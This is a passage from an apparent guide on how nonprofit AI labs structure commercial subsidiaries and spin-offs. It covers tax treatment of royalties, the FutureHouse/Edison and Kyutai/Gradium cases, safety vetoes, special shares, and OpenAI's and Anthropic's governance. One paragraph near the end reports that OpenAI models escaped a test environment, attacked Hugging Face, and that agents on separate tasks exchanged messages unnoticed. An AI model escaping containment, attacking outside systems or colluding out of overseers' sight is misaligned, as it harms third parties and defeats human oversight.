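Suppose the lab is a US charity and its subsidiary makes a profit of $10 million in a year. Ignoring state taxes, the subsidiary owes 21 per cent of that, or $2.1 million, in federal tax. If it pays the remaining $7.9 million to the lab as a dividend, the lab normally owes no tax on it.

Paying part of the money as a royalty seems to reduce the tax. If the company pays $4 million for the use of the predictor and the trademark, it can deduct that sum and pay tax on only $6 million. A charity normally owes no tax on royalties, so the $4 million would seem to go untaxed.

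Section 512(b)(13) of the US tax code closes this gap for a parent that owns more than half of the company. The parent must count the royalty as unrelated business income to the extent that it reduces the subsidiary's unrelated profit. The subsidiary's profit is unrelated if it would have been unrelated business income had the lab earned it directly, which depends on the lab's charitable purpose. If the profit is unrelated, the lab owes 21 per cent of the $4 million, or $840,000, before any deductions of its own. The figures in the last column of the table are for the other case, where the company's business is related to that purpose.

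| In millions of dollars | Dividend only | Royalty, unrelated business | Royalty, related business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before royalty and tax | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Royalty to the lab | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Company's tax at 21% | 2.10 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Dividend to the lab | 7.90 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Lab's tax on the royalty | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Lab keeps | 7.90 | 7.90 | 8.74 |

The royalty therefore saves $840,000 if the business is related to the lab's mission, and nothing if it is not. To be related, the business itself has to contribute importantly to the charitable purpose; spending the profit on research is not enough. A lab founded to reduce the dangers of AI might meet this test by selling a guardrail that makes other companies' agents safer, but selling toxicity predictions to a pesticide maker would be harder to defend.

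A royalty is useful even if it saves no tax. The lab can receive it every quarter, including in years when the company makes no profit and can't pay a dividend. Regular payments also help show that the licence is a real agreement between two organisations. An exception in § 512(b)(13) can reduce the tax on payments under contracts already binding in August 2006, but a new lab can't use it.

### Canada treats charities and other nonprofits differently

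A registered charity in Canada that runs an unrelated business itself risks a penalty starting at 5 per cent of that business's gross revenue, and it can lose its registration for repeated breaches. It can put the business into a taxable company instead, although charitable foundations face tighter limits on owning companies than charities that mainly do their own work.

A Canadian charity can then receive the company's profits on better terms than an American one, because Canada has no equivalent of § 512(b)(13) for registered charities. Suppose the company makes C$10 million and pays 26.5 per cent tax, the usual combined federal and provincial rate in Quebec. If it pays out all its after-tax profit as a dividend, the charity receives C$7.35 million. If it instead pays the charity C$4 million of the profit as a reasonable royalty and the rest, after tax, as a dividend, the charity receives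 C$8.41 million in total.

The company can also donate to its parent. A Canadian company may deduct gifts to registered charities up to 75 per cent of its income for the year. If the company gave C$7.5 million, it would pay C$662,500 in tax on the remaining C$2.5 million. If it then paid the rest as a dividend, the charity would receive about C$9.34 million in total, but the company would have nothing left from that year's profit for the reserve it may need when it suspends a large customer.

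A nonprofit that isn't a registered charity can't use the donation option, because the company can't deduct gifts to it. It can receive dividends tax-free, but only while it keeps its exemption. The Canada Revenue Agency might treat a large, planned flow of dividends or royalties as a sign that the nonprofit exists partly to make a profit. If the agency withdrew the exemption, the nonprofit could owe tax on its other income as well. It should ask the agency for a ruling before it depends on the company's money.

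## Spinning off a separate company

A wholly owned subsidiary can draw only on sales, loans and whatever money its parent can provide. A lab that needs more can spin off a separate company, which brings the lab's technology to market and sells shares to investors. FutureHouse and Kyutai both did this in the autumn of 2025, and by the end of the year each new company had announced a $70 million funding round.

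### FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse in 2023 to build an "AI scientist", a system that proposes hypotheses, chooses experiments and analyses the results. FutureHouse's main funder was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In May 2025 FutureHouse opened a platform where researchers could use its systems, and demand soon exceeded supply. *Announcing Edison Scientific* (Rodriques and White, 2025) reported a large number of requests for higher usage limits and enquiries from senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies.

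They gave two reasons for serving these customers through a company. Building a product, taking payments and supporting customers was "not the right use of our philanthropic funding", which they wanted to keep for basic research that nobody else would pay for. Investors could also supply much more capital much faster.

The idea of a spin-off predates Edison Scientific, though the announcement presents the company as a response to demand. FutureHouse follows a model called the focused research organisation, a nonprofit with one fixed goal and a limited life of perhaps five to seven years. Adam Marblestone, who promotes this model, sat on FutureHouse's board, according to Impala's *FUTURE HOUSE INC*, a profile drawn from 2024 tax data. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such an organisation could "spin off companies" once it had completed its mission. When an interviewer for Latent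 Space's *Automating Science* suggested that Edison had always been more or less the plan, White agreed. But he doubted that FutureHouse could repeat it many times, because AI research has become so expensive.

Edison launched on 5 November 2025. Part of FutureHouse's staff moved to the company, which took over the platform the same day. It also launched Kosmos, a more capable AI scientist, at $200 a run (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025, *Kosmos*). Six weeks later, *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* (Rodriques and White, 2025) announced the funding round, led by Triatomic Capital, Spark Capital and an unnamed biotech investor. Two of the other investors had already backed Edison at its founding.

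FutureHouse now describes itself and Edison as "two independent organizations" with separate governance and a shared office. The systems FutureHouse developed are part of Edison's platform, and FutureHouse has access to Edison's technology. The lab therefore seems to depend on Edison for at least some of the tools it invented.

At the launch, Rodriques and White said they would run both organisations "for the time being", with "strict controls" against self-dealing and private benefit. In June 2026 White was Edison Scientific's chief technology officer and the lab's head of science, according to FutureHouse's *Andrew White*. In late October 2026, almost a year after the launch, Edison still listed Rodriques as chief executive of both organisations.

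### Kyutai and Gradium

Kyutai began in 2023 with €300 million in backing from Eric Schmidt and two French billionaires, Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé. It publishes its research openly and has concentrated on speech models, including one that can hold a spoken conversation. Its licences allowed commercial use, and many companies tried the models. Neil Zeghidour, one of Kyutai's founders, told Sifted (*Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt backs voice AI startup Gradium*, 2025) that the models could compete with anyone's, but that users could not bring them to the quality they needed. He said that forming a company was "not at all the plan to start with".

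In September 2025 Zeghidour founded Gradium with two other Kyutai scientists, Laurent Mazaré and Alexandre Défossez, and a former Google engineer, Olivier Teboul. On 2 December Gradium (2025) announced its $70 million round, led by the investment firms FirstMark Capital and Eurazeo. Niel, Saadé and Schmidt also invested. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Joins $100 Million Bet on Gradium Voice AI* (2026), an extension in July 2026 brought the total to $100 million, and the new investors included the chipmaker Nvidia.

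Kyutai owns shares in Gradium, and Gradium has access to the lab's continuing research. The lab has continued to release models publicly. Kyutai calls Gradium its "first spin-off", which suggests the lab may create others.

### What the two nonprofits have not disclosed

Both pairs of organisations have said much more about their investors than about the terms on which the company got the lab's work.

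| | FutureHouse and Edison | Kyutai and Gradium |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or transfer terms | Not public. | Not public. Anyone may use Kyutai's released models commercially, but Gradium also has access to continuing research. |
| The nonprofit's shares | FutureHouse has not said whether it holds any. | Kyutai is a shareholder. The size of its stake is not public. |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | The founders announced "strict controls" without describing them. | Not public. |
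| Donors who invested | The announcement names none, but it leaves out the names of many individual investors. | Niel, Saadé and Schmidt. |
| Safety conditions set by the nonprofit | Not public. | Not public. |

This doesn't show that the agreements are bad or lack safety conditions, since private companies seldom publish their licences. A US charity must report certain dealings with insiders' companies in its annual tax return, so FutureHouse's 2025 return may contain more details.

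FutureHouse's founders know that their technology could be dangerous. White tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and his work on ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry, set off fears about chemical and biological weapons and led to a White House briefing, according to Latent Space. Edison may well have strict safeguards, but if FutureHouse has no contractual right to insist on them, Edison's managers could drop them without asking the lab.

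For Gradium, the obvious danger is that someone will imitate a real person's voice. Gradium's launch statement says users can create custom voices, and a fraudster could use one to impersonate someone's daughter on the telephone. Kyutai could have cooperated only on the condition that customers get consent from anyone whose voice they copy. Neither organisation has said whether Kyutai did so. Kyutai could not add such a condition to models it had already released for commercial use, but it could attach one to research it has not yet published.

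The donors' investment in Gradium also needs care, because a person who funds a lab and then buys shares in its spin-off may profit from research that the donation paid for. There is no evidence that Kyutai's donors paid too little for their shares, and the participation of outside investors makes that less likely. But the share price does not show whether Kyutai received enough for its contribution. If the lab received too little for its research, every investor gained, including those who paid a fair price for their shares.

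### What a lab gains and loses

The financial gain is largest for a small lab. FutureHouse spent about $9.5 million in 2024, according to Impala, so Edison's first big round would have paid for more than seven years at that rate. Kyutai's donors, by contrast, had promised much more than Gradium has raised. Zeghidour told Sifted that a nonprofit is hard to keep going when training AI costs so much, and that the company will help to sustain the research in the longer term.

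That depends on what Kyutai's shares are eventually worth, and the lab may have to wait many years to find out. Stanford earned little from its shares in companies other than Google, so a lab that needs money for next year's salaries should ask for a licence fee as well as shares.

The companies have also reached customers that the labs would have struggled to serve. Gradium had a dozen paying customers within three months. Edison Scientific later agreed to deploy Kosmos across Pfizer's research and development, with Edison's engineers working alongside Pfizer's scientists. FutureHouse, which says it has 10 to 20 people, could hardly have spared the staff for that work.

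Unlike a nonprofit, a spin-off can also offer its employees shares, which helps it compete with large AI companies for engineers. The lab may lose its own staff to the spin-off for the same reason. Built In's *Edison Scientific* listed 47 employees in June 2026, at least twice as many as FutureHouse had. Kyutai lost three of its founding scientists to Gradium, although Gradium says its team remains close to the lab's researchers.

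The founders' attention is harder to measure. Someone who runs both organisations can move ideas quickly between them, but the company, with investors and a drug company waiting for results, will usually have the more urgent problems. Zeghidour told Sifted that Gradium was under "a very strong speed constraint" because its competitors were so large. A company under that kind of pressure would find it hard to give a scientist another month to test a safeguard.

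The lab's research agenda may change too. FutureHouse's 2024 tax data listed its mission as building an AI scientist. Its website now lists the mission as using AI scientists to accelerate fundamental science, though an answer further down the page still mentions building one. Edison Scientific says that FutureHouse works on basic biology and educational access, while the company brings the AI scientist to researchers and industry. This may suit FutureHouse, which can do the science its founders wanted to automate. The same division would be worrying at a safety lab, because the people studying how the system fails would no longer be building it.

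Meanwhile, the company can move further from its origins. In June 2026, Edison Scientific (2026) announced a partnership with Population Health Partners, an investment firm, to create new biotechnology companies. That could produce useful medicines, but it is a very different business from selling researchers access to a platform.

Free public access can also become less certain. At the launch, the founders committed Edison to a "generous free tier" for scientists. In December they said academics and students would continue to get 650 free credits a month, enough for three runs of Kosmos, but that they could not promise to continue this indefinitely. If free access is part of the lab's charitable purpose, the lab should make it a term of the licence so that the company can't end it when money is short.

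### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI

A spin-off can go badly when insiders own part of the company, as Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a nonprofit hospital in New York, learned in 2018. Over decades of examining tissue from cancer patients, its pathologists had built up an archive of 25 million slides. Paige.AI, a start-up launched that February with $25 million in venture capital, wanted digital images of the slides to train software that detects cancer. The hospital gave it exclusive access to the archive for eight years and took about 9 per cent of its shares.

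All three founders came from the hospital. Norman Selby sat on the executive committee of its board, David Klimstra chaired the pathology department, and Thomas Fuchs ran a research laboratory there. Three other board members invested in the company. According to ProPublica, which worked with the New York Times to investigate the deal, the hospital obtained no independent valuation of the archive and invited no competing bids.

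The hospital's defence was that nobody else wanted to pay. Gregory Raskin, who was in charge of technology development, said the work was valuable but "incredibly expensive". Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, said the board members had invested only because the hospital was desperate and could not find other investors. Yet Klimstra had told colleagues that Google twice asked for access to the slides and that the hospital refused. Beattie denied that there had ever been serious talks with Google. An open invitation to bid would have shown whether anyone else was willing to pay.

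As precautions, the hospital required board members with a stake in the company to stay out of board decisions about it, and a law firm reviewed the documents. But to value the licence, the hospital relied on some of the company's investors, with guidance from hedge fund managers on its own board. Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert, compared this method to throwing a dart at a wall. Investors in a start-up gain if it pays less for its main asset, so the hospital should not have relied on them for the valuation.

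The hospital's problem was that it could not prove nine per cent was a fair price when people asked, though it was not obviously too little. It is several times the share that Tulane asks of its software start-ups, and ProPublica reported no official finding that the deal was unlawful. Marcus Owens, a former head of the tax authority's division for exempt organisations, thought it "awfully coincidental" that people with influence over the archive had ended up with exclusive use of it.

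Many of the hospital's staff were angry as well. Pathologists objected that three colleagues had received shares in a company built on the work of the whole department, and some learned of the deal from the internet. Others worried about using patients' records for profit, even with the names removed. The hospital had not decided how to spend any money it made from the company.

The hospital cancelled a fundraising campaign it had planned to call "Harnessing Big Data", according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2018). Klimstra said he would give up his shares, and Selby pledged to donate some of his profits. The hospital also stopped board members from investing in its start-ups or joining their boards. But NYSSTLC's *Should Board Members be Prohibited from Investing in or Holding Board Positions* notes that the ban on investing covered only new deals, so the contract with Paige.AI stayed in force.

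### How to separate the company from the lab

Suppose two scientists at the lab in the running example want to form a company to sell the toxicity predictor. They will own most of its shares at first, and they expect to raise C$20 million within a few months. The lab has to settle the terms while the founders still need something from it.

#### List what the company will get

The list should cover the weights, code, data, patents, trademarks and any customer accounts, and note who else has rights in each. Memorial Sloan Kettering, for instance, did not give Paige.AI exclusive access to slides from federally funded research. The toxicity data may similarly come from a hospital that allowed only academic use.

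The list should also cover advantages that don't look like property. Anyone could download Kyutai's published models, so Gradium's advantage must have come largely from its founders' knowledge and its access to new research. A lab that priced only its published weights would conclude that it was giving away almost nothing. If the company will see results six months before everyone else, the lab should charge for that early access.

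#### Get an independent price

A valuer can estimate the predictor's value from the cost of rebuilding it, the prices companies have paid for similar models, or the income it should produce. Using the income method, the valuer might forecast no sales in the company's first year, C$2 million in the second, C$10 million in the third, and C$20 million in each of the next two, after which a newer model replaces the predictor. If an unconnected company would pay a royalty of 10 per cent, the lab would receive C$5.2 million over the five years. Because the sales are uncertain and the money comes late, the valuer might discount the royalties by 30 per cent a year, which makes the licence worth about C$1.8 million today.

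If the sales forecasts were twice as high, the licence would be worth C$3.6 million. The founders know the market best and will probably supply the forecasts, but they pay less for the licence if their forecasts are low. They have the opposite incentive when they talk to investors. The lab should also give the valuer the forecasts from the investor presentation, and ask the founders to explain any difference.

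Inviting other bids helps check the valuation, even if the lab prefers its own scientists' company. A slightly lower offer from a buyer who accepts the safety conditions may serve the lab's purpose better than a higher one from a buyer who doesn't, but the board should record that as its reason for taking the lower offer.

#### Keep conflicted people out of the decision

Under American tax rules, a charity's deal with an insider is presumed fair if directors with no conflict of interest approved it in advance, relied on suitable evidence of value, and recorded their reasons at the time. The evidence can be an independent appraisal or competing bids. The tax authority can still challenge the price, but it has to produce evidence of its own.

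Without that protection, underpricing a licence can be expensive. Suppose a US lab grants the company a licence worth $3.6 million for $1.8 million. If the founders count as insiders and hold more than 35 per cent of the company's votes, the company counts as an insider too. It would owe a tax of 25 per cent of the $1.8 million shortfall, or $450,000, and would also have to pay the lab the shortfall. If it didn't pay the lab in time, it would owe a further tax of 200 per cent of the shortfall. In Canada, the charity itself pays the penalty for giving an insider an undue benefit, and the penalty starts at 105 per cent of the benefit.

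US law is stricter with private foundations, which are charities that typically depend on one donor or family. It normally bars them from selling assets to insiders or to companies that insiders control, even at a fair price. A lab with a single large donor should find out which rules apply to it before planning a spin-off.

Anyone who will own shares in the company, work for it or invest in it, including a donor on the board, should stay out of both the negotiation and the vote. That may leave very few people to decide. The 2024 tax data list three FutureHouse directors, one of whom was Rodriques. If only two directors are left, the lab should appoint more before it starts negotiating.

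The conflict continues after the vote if one person runs both organisations. When the company's engineers discover that a customer has disconnected the guardrail, the chief executive has 72 hours to report it to the lab, which he also runs. A committee of directors with no conflict of interest should therefore receive the reports and decide whether to enforce the licence. The lab should also set a date by which the founders must choose one job, because a temporary arrangement can last for years.

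#### License, and keep the right to do research

If the lab transfers ownership of the predictor to the company, the safety conditions are only the company's promises, which may not bind a later buyer. If the lab licenses the predictor instead, it remains the owner and can end the licence after a serious breach.

Investors often prefer an assignment, since they don't want to put C$20 million into a company that could lose its only product if the lab sends a termination notice. The lab can address much of this concern by promising not to end the licence over a late payment, for which money is an adequate remedy. It can reserve the right to terminate for a short list of safety breaches and have an independent expert decide disputed cases quickly.

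The licence should also limit the company's field of use. If the company later changed direction, as Edison did when it began creating biotechnology companies, it would have to go back to the lab, which could then consider whether the old safety conditions suited the new use.

Research rights need to cover later versions as well as the original. FutureHouse has access to Edison's technology, but the two have not said how long that will last or whether the lab can inspect the underlying models. An account on the company's platform would not be enough for a safety lab, since some of its research needs the weights. The central clause might read:

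> The Lab keeps ownership of the Predictor and licenses the Company to use it only to test candidate medicines. "Predictor" includes any model trained from its weights or on its answers. The Company must give the Lab a working copy of each new version, which the Lab may use for research and safety testing. The Lab may publish its findings after giving the Company 30 days to remove trade secrets. The safety conditions in Schedule A apply to every version and every customer.

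#### Attach the safety conditions before the money comes in

The lab's bargaining position is strongest before the company has raised any money, because investors are unlikely to fund a company that has no rights to its product. That period can be short. Edison had two venture investors at its founding, and Gradium announced its $70 million round about three months after the company started. A lab that waits until the company is established to add safety conditions will probably be too late.

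Investors who see the conditions before they buy can offer a little less for their shares if they expect the guardrail and the audits to cost the company, say, 5 per cent of its sales. If the lab proposes the same conditions a year later, existing investors bear the cost and can reasonably object that they paid for a company without them. The founders should therefore show every investor the signed licence before taking any money.

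Even a good licence restricts the company less as it develops its own technology. On the day Edison took over FutureHouse's platform, it offered a successor to the lab's earlier AI scientist. White has said that the company took many of its ideas from FutureHouse, and a licence can't restrict ideas that the lab has published without a patent. If the company trains a new predictor from scratch, it no longer needs the lab's permission to run it and can leave out the guardrail. To prevent that, the lab needs a power inside the company, such as a veto that later investors cannot remove.

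## Keeping control of safety once investors own shares

Suppose the lab in the running example forms the company itself and starts with all one million shares. The company then issues new shares to its staff, to its first ("seed") investors, and to investors in two later rounds. The lab never sells a share, but its million shares become a smaller fraction of the total, which investors call dilution.

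| Event | New shares | Total shares | The lab's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab forms the company | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Staff receive 20% | 250,000 | 1,250,000 | 80% |
| Seed investors buy 20% | 312,500 | 1,562,500 | 64% |
| Investors in the next round buy 20% | 390,625 | 1,953,125 | 51.2% |
| Investors in the round after that buy 15% | 344,669 | 2,297,794 | 43.5% |

Each share issue multiplies the lab's stake by the fraction of the company that existing shareholders keep, so the lab ends with 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 43.5 per cent.

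The lab may be much richer than when it owned the whole company. If the last investors pay C$30 million for their 15 per cent, the company is worth C$200 million and the lab's shares about C$87 million. But shareholders normally elect the directors by majority vote, and the other holders now have 56.5 per cent. If they vote together, they can choose a board that regards the guardrail as an unnecessary expense. To keep its majority, the lab would have had to buy about C$13 million of the new shares.

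Investors can gain power even while the lab has a majority, because they often ask for a board seat and a veto over new shares or large loans. A lab that loses its majority may still block some decisions. Canadian federal law requires two-thirds of the votes cast to change a company's articles, so a lab with 43.5 per cent of the votes can block a change. In Delaware, where most large American start-ups incorporate, a majority of the shares is normally enough, so the other shareholders could rewrite the company's purpose without the lab's consent.

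### Rights that do not shrink with the stake

The lab can keep powers that don't depend on the size of its stake, but it has to write them into the company's articles or a contract while it still has enough votes to do so. Neither Edison Scientific nor Gradium has disclosed any such power for the lab it came from.

A special share gives its holder fixed rights, however little the share is worth. The lab might hold one share that lets it appoint three of the five directors and block a sale of the company. It would keep those rights even if it sold all its ordinary shares.

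The charter's consent clause has to cover mergers as well as amendments. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court held that a merger could take away the rights of a class of shares without that class's consent, because the company's charter required consent only for amendments. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave a class of shareholders a vote on a merger because their company's charter included the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

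The right to appoint directors gives the lab less control than it seems to. Directors normally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so a director appointed by the lab can't simply vote as the lab instructs. If she votes to release the predictor's weights because she thinks it is good for the company, the lab can replace her, but the weights may be public by then.

A veto over defined releases lets the lab stop the decision itself. It resembles the reserved powers of a wholly owned subsidiary's parent, except that other shareholders now have a reason to remove it. The clause might read:

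> While the Lab holds the Special Share, the Company must not deliver the Weights to anyone, release them publicly or approve a new guardrail without the Lab's written consent. If the Lab does not answer within ten working days, it has refused. Nobody may remove or weaken this right, whether by amendment, merger, transfer of assets or otherwise, without the same consent.

A purpose clause guides directors in decisions that nobody listed in advance. The usual American form is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. The directors may give safety very little weight as long as they consider it. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, and those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or,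 in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

The lab also keeps its power under the licence for the predictor. Investors can't remove by vote a term that ends the licence after a safety breach, although the term matters less once the company has its own model.

| Right | Who can enforce it | How the lab can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Special share | The lab, or whoever else holds the share | The holder gives it up, or a merger cancels it under careless wording. |
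| Appointing directors | The lab | The appointees come to share the investors' view. |
| Veto over defined releases | The lab | The company releases something the definition doesn't cover. |
| Purpose clause | Shareholders with enough shares | The other shareholders amend it, unless the lab has a veto. |
| Licence that ends after a breach | The lab | The lab agrees to new terms, or the company no longer needs its model. |

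The lab can also give up any of these rights in negotiations. Investors may wait until the company is two months from running out of money, then offer C$20 million if the lab gives up its veto. If the lab refuses, the company may close, and the lab would lose its shares and its access to the technology. A separate trust with no financial stake could hold the special share instead. The trust would find it easier to refuse, but it might know less about the model.

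### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control on paper

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for research. The nonprofit kept control, and OpenAI capped the profits that investors and employees could receive. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

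In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

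The episode showed that a board with full legal control could not replace a chief executive whom the staff and investors wanted to keep. It didn't test a safety veto, since an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concern about safety.

#### The plan to give up control

The failed dismissal started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit focused on charity in health care, education and science. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to intervene.

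In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change partly to prompting by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's lawyers complained of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a defence against one group of critics.

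OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had opposed the original plan, compares the three arrangements:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's power | Controls the company's management. | Has the votes of a minority shareholder. | Appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions. |
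| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions. | Not required. | In safety and security decisions. |
| Attorneys general | Can oversee the company through the nonprofit. | Lose nearly all oversight of the company. | Can oversee how the nonprofit uses its powers, and enforce the agreed terms. |
| The nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps. | Reportedly 9% to 19%. | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold. |

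The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gained a much larger stake but lost much of its control. Its 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

#### The Class N share

The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the rights attached to it. Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote for directors. The foundation can also block changes that would particularly harm the Class N holder, including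 changes made through a merger.

These rights don't depend on the 26 per cent, so the foundation could sell its ordinary shares and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. But those shares help protect the directors it chooses. Not For Private Gain explains that shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation votes its 26 per cent against a dismissal, investors need about 90 per cent of the remaining shares to pass it. If the foundation had sold its ordinary shares, they would need only two-thirds of the total.

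OpenAI has dealt with the problem of directors' divided duties on safety and security. Its certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission in these matters and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. But the certificate leaves "safety and security" largely undefined, so although it clearly covers a decision to release a dangerous model, it may not cover a decision to lobby against a safety law.

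#### The power to stop a release

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the papers sent to its directors.

The committee's approval right comes from a contract between the foundation and the company, which OpenAI has not published. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee therefore has to know enough about a model to intervene before the chief executive approves it.

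Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so when they exercise the foundation's powers, they are mostly supervising themselves. The agreements gave the foundation a year to have a second director who serves only on its own board, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that two months earlier, the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, had joined both boards. Campaigners noted that both banks are OpenAI customers.

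The foundation's wealth also gives these directors a reason to hesitate. The foundation is the largest American charity, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and its wealth depends mainly on OpenAI's share price. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the foundation's right to extra shares will make it favour speed. According to OpenAI, however, the number of extra shares depends on the price after 15 years, so the right rewards long-term growth more than an early release.

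#### What the attorneys general can enforce

The agreement with California can end only if both sides consent, and a court in San Francisco decides disputes about it. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights. The 21 days don't start until he has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the foundation's expense.

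But this is a right to notice, not a veto. To stop a change, he would have to persuade a court that it breached the agreement or the directors' charitable duties. The agreement also lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up its Class N stock. The list of events that require notice doesn't expressly include giving up the stock, though doing so would arguably be a change of control.

In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The current attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured similar commitments, as well as advance notice of major governance changes. Ordinary people can complain to either attorney general but can't enforce these terms themselves.

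Public officials don't need investors' money, but they have other interests. The first commitment in the California agreement is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the agreement's introduction mentions the thousands of jobs the company provides. An attorney general may hesitate to sue an employer that could leave. However, Bracy, who belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI, says the California attorney general's office confirmed in 2026 that it was still investigating the company.

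#### Musk sued too late

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning the charity into a money-making business behind his back. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the foundation up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026). Musk also wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company.

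On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found that Elon Musk had missed the deadline for suing OpenAI. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge replied that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

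The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict gives other labs no guidance on how far a charity may go in turning its work into a business. But it shows that a donor can't wait years to see how a restructuring turns out before suing. A donor who cares about a lab's safety veto could make the veto a term of the grant and require the lab to give notice before changing it.

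#### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). His testimony weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But Kolter didn't say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why.

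The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Staff had noticed as early as May that agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but had not understood the significance. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings, or whether it would have stopped the tests if it had.

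OpenAI slowed training in August and paused it for its most advanced models in September. On 28 September it said it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* both attribute the delay to the company and quote its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, but neither mentions the committee.

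There is no public evidence that the committee ordered any of these pauses, or that it has ever stopped a release that the company's managers were determined to make, though it may have acted in private.

It may also lack the staff to try. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works full time on overseeing the company for the foundation. The California agreement entitles the foundation to reasonable free help from the company's staff, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. But the committee would then depend on people whose careers are with the company they are checking.

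### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, relies on a trust instead of a nonprofit parent as its safeguard. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds one share, which it cannot sell or profit from, and elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven founders elect the other three through another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the general votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026) reports that the trust can't appoint or remove one of its four directors without the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control, so it can fill only three seats on its own. The trust also has no say in daily management, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar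 at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule that the board must decide on risky releases. OpenAI's committee can halt a release directly, while Anthropic's trustees would have to replace directors and hope that the new ones act in time. However, the trustees have no financial stake to protect, unlike the OpenAI Foundation.

### Does formal control work?

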